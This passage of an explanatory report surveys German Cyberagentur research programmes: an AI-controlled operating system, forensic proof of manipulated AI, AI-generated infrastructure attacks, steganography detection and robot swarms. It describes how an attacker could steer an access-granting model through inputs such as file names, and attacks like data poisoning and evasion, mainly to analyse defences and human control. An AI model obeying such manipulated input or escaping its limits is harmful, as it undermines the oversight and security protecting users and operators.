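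Another federal company, the passport producer Bundesdruckerei, has been quicker, putting a benchmark called MÖVE online on 14 July 2026. Bundesdruckerei's *MÖVE-Benchmark geht online* (2026) reports that the benchmark compares more than 50 language models for use in public administration, on performance, security and democratic values. The BSI and the Fraunhofer institute AISEC cooperated on the project. An office that has to choose a model now will get more from MÖVE than from HEGEMON. But the Bundesdruckerei compares existing models, while the HEGEMON teams also adapt models to specialised tasks and have competitors look for gaps in their tests.

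### AI as an operating system

In a newer programme, Artificial Intelligence as an Operating System (AI-as-OS), the agency wants to find out whether AI could control the computer itself. A user can ignore a poor answer from a map chatbot, but no person would check each decision made by such a system. The agency put the programme out to tender on 28 October 2026, with an estimated budget of 6.5 million euros before VAT (Cyberagentur, 2026). Teams can apply until 10 December 2026, so there are no contractors yet. The budget is well below the 20 to 50 million euros that the agency's competitions normally cost, and even below that of DFKI's PROTECT project.

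AI agents can already carry out tasks on a computer. The Cyberagentur's programme page, *Artificial Intelligence as an Operating System (AI-as-OS)*, mentions OpenClaw, an open-source program that can manage calendars and files. But such agents still depend on an ordinary operating system and its permissions, as the Cyberagentur's *When AI Becomes the Operating System* points out. AI-as-OS is about the operating system itself.

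The kernel, the central part of an operating system, distributes the computer's resources among programs. A processor core can normally run only one program at a time, so the kernel interrupts each program after a few milliseconds and chooses the next. It also gives each program its own area of memory, which other programs cannot read. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel checks whether the program has permission. Programmers have written the rules for all these decisions in advance.

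The research has three fields. The first is architecture, or how engineers would design an operating system around AI from the start. A model needs a processor and memory to run, so some conventional code has to start it and give it both. A kernel also often has to choose the next program within a few millionths of a second, and a large language model is thousands of times too slow for that. The AI would have to be a much smaller model, or set general priorities for conventional code to apply.

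The second field is AI control of processes, memory and other resources. A model might learn that an officer opens the same mapping program every morning and load it in advance. It might also detect that a video call needs more processor time than a software update.

The third field covers control, security and stability. The agency wants the system's decisions to be traceable and controllable, and wants AI to detect and respond to attacks. For example, the AI could stop a program that suddenly encrypts thousands of files, which is typical of ransomware. Some backup programs do the same, however, and stopping them could itself cause data loss.

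### What becomes harder to guarantee

Fixed scheduling rules let engineers calculate the longest time a program can wait. If ten programs take turns and each gets 10 milliseconds, none waits longer than 90 milliseconds for its next turn. A learned model may shorten the average wait but occasionally leave one program waiting for several seconds. This is annoying on an office computer, but in a drone's flight control it could make the drone crash. Testers cannot try every combination of programs, and retraining may change the model's behaviour. An attacker might also find out what the model responds to and write a program that gets nearly all the processor time.

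Access rights raise a more serious problem. A conventional kernel looks up a permission and returns the same result every time, whatever the program or its data contain. A model that takes context into account could be stricter, for instance by blocking a payroll program from opening personnel files at three in the morning. But an attacker could influence the model through any input it uses, even a file name. If an email assistant follows an instruction hidden in a message, a conventional operating system can still block its access to other files, but this protection is lost if the model that grants access is itself manipulated.

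Engineers could keep a small conventional core that enforces strict limits on the AI's decisions. For example, the core might guarantee every program a turn within 100 milliseconds and grant only rights that an administrator has approved. This would preserve the most important guarantees, and the EVIT teams could perhaps verify such a core. But the AI would function less as the operating system as the core kept more of the decisions.

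The agency leaves open which decisions a model should be allowed to make and how people can keep control. Because nobody can approve thousands of decisions per second, people would need to set limits beforehand, check records afterwards and have an off switch that works independently of the AI.

The Cyberagentur calls the field "largely speculative". It does not know whether anyone can build an AI-controlled operating system and control it securely, or whether it would be safer, more efficient or more stable than existing ones. With 6.5 million euros, the teams are more likely to produce designs and prototypes of individual functions than a complete system. A well-supported finding that some kernel decisions should stay with conventional code would also be useful, since large technology companies are already building AI deep into their operating systems and hardware.

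## AI in forensics, infrastructure protection and unmanned systems

When an AI system makes a harmful decision, investigators may have to find out whether someone manipulated the system and prove it in court. The Cyberagentur funds research on this problem through its programme Forensics of Intelligent Systems (FIS). Other programmes use AI to control robots or look for threats to infrastructure.

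### Proving that someone manipulated an AI system

Digital forensics means securing and analysing data so that it can serve as evidence. Researchers often study how AI can help with this, for instance by drafting reports. According to the Cyberagentur's *Forensics of Intelligent Systems (FIS)* (2023), hardly anyone works on the reverse problem of examining a misbehaving AI system in a way that meets legal rules.

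The Cyberagentur's *Making AI legally compliant* (2025) uses the example of a program that preselects job applicants by their CVs. If someone manipulates the training data, the program may systematically disadvantage applicants with certain backgrounds. A rejected applicant cannot see this, and the company may not notice it either.

An investigator would first have to secure an exact copy of the model version that made the decisions. The investigator then calculates a hash of this copy, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. The investigator must also secure the training data, including earlier versions and the labels. The logs should show who added data, when each training run took place, and which CVs the program received and how it scored them.

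Suppose investigators suspect version 7 of the program. They write 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for the applicant's country of birth. Version 6 selects 300 of the applicants born in Germany and 298 of those born abroad, while version 7 selects 300 and 210. In the training data for version 7, the investigators find 400 applicants born abroad whose label someone changed from "suitable" to "unsuitable". According to the logs, one account made all the changes in one night. Finally, the investigators retrain version 7 with the original labels. If the gap between the two groups disappears, the changed labels caused it.

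The gap alone would not prove manipulation, because a model can also learn discrimination from accurate records of past recruiters' decisions. The logs show when and how the change happened, but they do not prove who made it, since someone may have stolen the password.

The other side's expert must be able to repeat the tests on the same copy of the model and get the same result. Otherwise the court has to take the first expert's word for it. The investigators also need to document who had the evidence at each point and what they did with it, so that nobody can plausibly accuse them of altering the model. German judges weigh evidence freely, so no certificate makes a forensic method automatically convincing, and an expert has to be able to explain it.

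### Why neural networks are hard to examine

Every training example, whether or not someone has tampered with it, slightly shifts many of a network's parameters, so nobody can tell from a parameter which examples shaped it.

Repeating the training on identical data can also produce a slightly different model. Training usually involves random choices, and graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The investigators might therefore have to train 20 models with the changed labels and 20 without, and compare the groups. Their finding would then be statistical, and the defence could dispute it on those grounds.

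FIS concentrates on systems that keep learning in use, which are harder still because they overwrite their earlier state. By the time the police seize such a system, the version that made the decision may no longer exist. Saving every version takes a lot of storage. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so hourly copies would add up to about 123 terabytes a year. Storing only the new training data needs far less space, but investigators then have to reconstruct the old version by training, with the problems just described.

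The three kinds of attack that the agency wants to use for testing also leave different traces. Data poisoning leaves altered examples in the training data. An evasion attack changes only the input, as with the sticker on the traffic sign, so the model is intact and the evidence is gone if nobody stored the input. An inversion attack reconstructs training data from the model's answers, and the only trace may be an unusual series of queries.

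The research teams therefore want operators to record and store digital evidence in advance, so that it is available after an incident. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Sustainable reinforcement of cyber security and the rule of law* calls this "forensic readiness". It makes sense when the operator is the victim, but helps much less when the operator is the suspect, for example a company that skewed its own hiring program. Criminals are unlikely to keep complete logs of their AI systems for the police. Data protection law also prevents companies from keeping some evidence indefinitely, such as rejected applicants' CVs.

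The agency published the FIS call in September 2023 (Cyberagentur, 2023), received nine short concepts and signed three contracts on 9 December 2025. It chose one contractor for each type of AI system, so the three do not compete for the same task, unlike the RSML teams.

| Project | Lead contractor | AI systems | Planned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIDE | Mannheim University of Applied Sciences | Text-based systems, especially in cybersecurity | Detecting manipulation, attacks and anomalies in line with evidence rules and the EU's AI Act |
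| EMAS-AI | Atos, an IT company | Image and video systems that keep learning | Attacking existing models in a laboratory to see which traces could be used in court |
| FORAImobility | ZF Friedrichshafen, a car parts supplier | Self-driving vehicles and similar systems | Building the recording of evidence into the design |

All three consortia include legal expertise. INSIDE's partners include the Bundeswehr University Munich and the University of Twente, and ZF works with legal researchers at the University of Konstanz. In EMAS-AI, Fraunhofer AISEC plays the defender in the simulated attacks. It focuses particularly on model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model to prepare other attacks. This complicates forensics because the attacker can practise on the copy without leaving any trace in the victim's logs.

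The agency has named no budget for FIS in its announcement or on the programme page. The teams have worked under contract for a year, but the published descriptions still cover only their plans. They give no example of a method that has detected a manipulation or that a court has accepted.

### ATARA: attacks and defences from public data

On 29 July 2025 the Cyberagentur (2025) announced Automated Threat and Response Assessment (ATARA), a programme in which AI uses public information to work out possible attacks on critical infrastructure and then proposes defences. Siri Reinhold, who heads the programme, wants to know whether AI can come up with attacks that human experts have not considered.

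The contractor has to train a suitable model and write a scientific report. According to the Cyberagentur's *Automated Threat and Response Assessment (ATARA)*, technical experts independently develop scenarios and also assess what the AI produces. Keeping these tasks separate is sensible, because experts who have already read the AI's proposals may believe they would have thought of them anyway.

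Suppose the AI proposes 40 attacks. The experts also listed 25 of these, and they consider 12 of the other 15 unrealistic. Defenders would then have to read 40 proposals to find three worth investigating. Those three are new only to this group of experts, and an assessment on paper does not show that an attack would succeed or that the proposed defence would stop it.

A system that finds new attacks is also useful to attackers. The agency chose public data deliberately because attackers can use the same data. An operator can also protect revealing information only if it knows what the information reveals. This is a good reason to do the research, but the results could still help attackers. Combining sources that are each public and innocuous can produce a conclusion that is neither. An attacker could use it at once, whereas an operator may need years to rebuild a plant.

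As safeguards, the agency says that the AI may use only public information, that human experts assess the results, and that the contractor must hand over the whole system, including the source code and normally all the training data, so that the agency can check it. But the handover protects against misuse only if the contractor keeps no copy. The tender page includes no requirement for the contractor to delete its copies, no limits on who may read the report, and no procedure for the agency to warn an operator whose plant is found to be vulnerable. The full tender documents may contain such rules.

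It is also unclear whether anyone is doing the work. Companies and institutes had until 29 August 2025 to apply to take part in the tender. The Cyberagentur's *Awards* (2024), a list last updated in January 2026, still marked ATARA as out to tender. That label is unreliable, since the list marked HEGEMON the same way two months after dida had started work on it. By late November 2026, ATARA was missing from the agency's programme list, and no other programme on it had a matching description. No award, new name or cancellation appears to be public.

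The agency may have awarded the contract without announcing it, since it keeps some projects secret, or it may have received no suitable bid. ATARA was probably small, because it was a national tender and the agency based the procedure on one that German authorities normally use for contracts below the EU's value thresholds.

### High-security infrastructure: less AI than planned

The Cyberagentur had much larger plans for AI in its older programme on high-security systems, HSK. Gerald Walther of the agency presented the idea at the trade fair it-sa in October 2021. According to it-sa 365's *A shield update for critical systems?* (2021), the agency wanted a single solution that would use AI to help predict attacks on especially sensitive systems, detect them almost immediately, close security gaps automatically and preserve traces that could identify the attackers.

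The call followed on 17 June 2022. It was worth 30 million euros, the agency's largest tender up to then, according to the Cyberagentur's *30 Millionen für Forschung zum Schutz kritischer Systeme* (2022). On 20 August 2024, the three remaining teams presented their work, and a jury chose two of them for the longest phase, with up to 10 million euros each (Cyberagentur, 2024). If both receive the full amount, this phase will use two thirds of the original budget.

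ATTRIBUT, led by the University of Magdeburg, investigates malware attacks that use hidden communication. Attackers can hide a message in an ordinary picture by changing the colours of some pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, a technique called steganography. A company's filters let the picture through, and malware already on the network reads the message. The researchers want to get better at detecting such channels and to investigate the attacks that use them.

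SOVEREIGN, led by the University of Hamburg, is developing a defence platform for critical infrastructure that uses AI and zero trust. Under zero trust, a system checks every access request, including those from inside its own network. An intruder who has taken over one office computer therefore cannot automatically reach the controls of a power station.

The jury dropped MANTRA, a project by the company asvin. Walther still saw potential in its results and said asvin could use them in later bids. In HSK, the agency has eliminated a team that had already done research, which has not yet happened in RSML.

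AI plays a smaller part in the two remaining projects than in the 2021 plan. The agency mentions it only for SOVEREIGN, and Walther summed up the projects as work on secure hardware and steganography detection. Both are useful, but neither is an AI that predicts attacks and repairs systems by itself. In late November 2026 the agency still listed HSK as in its project phase. It appears to have published no test results for either project since the selection.

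### An early-warning radar for cybercrime

The Cybercrime Early Warning Radar, part of the programme on future cybercrime, revives the idea of predicting attacks. The agency signed a contract for it on 25 November 2025 with Ventel, a company whose chief executive is the researcher C. Jordan Howell. According to the Cyberagentur's *Early warning system for cybercrime* (2025), Ventel is combining AI with social science methods to find technical, structural and cultural patterns of cybercrime in Germany and several comparison countries. The police and other authorities would see the resulting warnings on an interactive dashboard.

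For example, the system might find that a certain kind of fraud usually reaches Germany some months after becoming common in countries with similar payment systems. The police could then warn banks in advance. However, recorded crime includes only the crimes that victims report and the police register. If one country makes reporting easier, its figures rise, and a model trained on them may misclassify the increase as a wave of attacks.

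A fair test would give the system only data from before a certain date and compare its forecasts with what happened afterwards. The system should also beat a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be like this year. Testing becomes harder once authorities act on the warnings, because a successful warning may prevent the attacks that would have confirmed it.

The agency held a symposium on future cybercrime in Halle on 29 and 30 September 2026, with some 60 researchers and potential users. It featured three projects, including the radar and a study of what cybercrime might look like in 2030 and 2040. The Cyberagentur's *Thinking Ahead on Cybercrime* (2026) reports that researchers presented preliminary findings and gave a first look at demonstrators. Users could say which tools they needed while there was still time to make changes. A demonstrator can show the police whether a dashboard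 is practical, but the police would need a record of correct forecasts before relying on it.

### From an ideas competition to robot swarms

In its work on unmanned systems, the agency wants AI to control machines directly. This work began with HAL2025, an ideas competition on autonomous systems in swarms, which attracted 66 entries. Three finalists each received 40,000 euros to develop their ideas, according to the Cyberagentur (2024). The Cyberagentur's *Drei Finalisten starten in nächste Phase für HAL2025* (2025) lists the presidents of the BSI and ZITiS, a Bundeswehr general and senior officials from the interior and defence ministries among the jury for the final.

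Heiko Hamann, a professor at the University of Konstanz, won 100,000 euros for a concept for reliable communication and localisation in a mixed swarm. The electrical engineer Martin Matt came second with an idea for exploring unknown terrain. A team from the Fraunhofer institute IFF came third with a swarm of sensors that would assess dangers at large public events, including chemical and radioactive substances. The winning ideas were still concepts on paper. Three autonomous robots brought the envelopes to the stage at the ceremony on 28 August 2025, according to the Cyberagentur's *Five years of innovation for Germany's digital security* (2025). The agency spent 270,000 euros on the finalists, including the prizes for the runners-up, to choose a research topic.

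Hamann's subject became the core of IRiS, a programme on mixed robot swarms for crises and disasters. The agency published the call on 4 August 2026, and bids were due on 6 October. In late November it still listed IRiS as out to tender, so there are no contractors. The programme is to run for more than three years, according to the Cyberagentur's *IRIS* (2026). The agency expects a physical demonstration at technology readiness level 4 or 5, according to its *Unverbindliche Angebotswertschätzung (netto) und Abfrage IP-Rechte im Rahmen einer Markterkundung* (2026), a letter asking possible bidders to estimate their costs. The expected demonstration makes IRiS one of the programmes that may use the wider limits in the new strategy.

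### What robustness means for a swarm

A swarm can fail even though every robot in it works. Suppose a robot in a collapsed tunnel sends its pictures to the rescue team through four other robots. The message has to cross five links. If each link works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five work together only 59 per cent of the time:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A second, separate chain of the same length raises this to about 83 per cent:

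1 − (1 − 0.59)² ≈ 0.83

In practice the gain would often be smaller, because one jammer may disrupt both chains at once. The IRiS teams are therefore supposed to find ways for a swarm to anticipate a break in the link. A drone could move to a ridge before a ground vehicle disappears behind it, or the robots could switch to another means of communication. According to the Cyberagentur's *Robust interaction of robotic systems in heterogeneous swarms*, existing methods mostly react after the link has failed, or work only for identical robots in well-defined situations.

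A robot that has lost contact with the others may be broken or still working out of radio range. If the others treat it as failed too early, two robots end up doing the same job, and if they wait too long, the job is left undone. In a mixed swarm, the missing robot may also have been the only one with a thermal camera.

Sensor data can conflict as well. If five robots estimate the distance to a fire as 98, 100, 101, 102 and 400 metres, the average of about 160 metres is useless, but the median is 101. The median works as long as most robots are roughly right. It is harder to apply when a drone and a ground robot disagree about whether a road is passable, because the drone views the whole road from above while the ground robot detects mud up close.

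A hijacked robot can do more damage than a broken one because it can send different information to each of the others. Leslie Lamport and colleagues showed in the early 1980s that a group can reliably reach agreement despite f such members only if it has at least 3f + 1 members, unless they use unforgeable signatures on their messages. Without such signatures, a swarm needs at least four robots to tolerate one hijacked member and ten to tolerate three. The agency's descriptions of IRiS mention attacks on communication and localisation, but they do not specifically cover how a swarm should deal with a hijacked member. A bid that left this out would miss an important part of the security problem.

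The related programme MoIn-LaMAS is further along. Its teams are developing air and ground vehicles that set up a radio network where the existing one has failed. On 9 July 2026 the agency signed two-year contracts with the FZI Research Center for Information Technology and with DFKI, which also works on EVIT and HEGEMON. Both teams want robots to measure bandwidth, interference and terrain, and to choose autonomously where to place relays. If a relay fails, the network should reorganise itself (Cyberagentur, 2026). A demonstrator is planned, but the agency had not reported any results by early December 2026.

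MoIn-LaMAS could provide the network that an IRiS swarm needs, but a drone that hovers in one place to relay messages cannot search for survivors at the same time.

### Human control and military use

The two research areas in IRiS are robot cooperation and human control. The agency wants operators to understand what a swarm is doing and to be able to take over from it even when the radio link is intermittent.

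This is difficult because the operator may be looking at old information. If a drone flies at 15 metres per second and its last message is 20 seconds old, it may be 300 metres from its position on the screen. An order to turn left could then steer it into a building. One person also cannot steer 30 robots individually, so the operator would have to give general orders, such as to search one area and stay out of another. Someone also has to decide in advance whether robots that lose contact should stop, return or carry on with their last order. Carrying on is probably best in a search after an earthquake, but may not be near a border or a crowd. The agency leaves this choice to the researchers.

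The full name of IRiS refers to "crisis and disaster situations", but the agency also names the armed forces as users of unmanned systems, alongside the police and civil protection, and mentions conflict zones as a place where swarms could operate. The tasks it lists are reconnaissance, protection, transport, support and situational awareness. When it signed the MoIn-LaMAS contracts, the agency named civil protection, disaster management and border security as areas of use. Its programme page, *Mobile Infrastructure*, also gives electronic warfare as one reason for the research.

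Neither programme's tasks include weapons, but the published descriptions also contain no rule against armed use. Software that keeps a swarm together under jamming would work much the same way whether the drones carried cameras or explosives. In its letter on IRiS, the agency asked bidders whether they would release their results as open source to strengthen German research. If they did, the agency would have little control over who else used the software.
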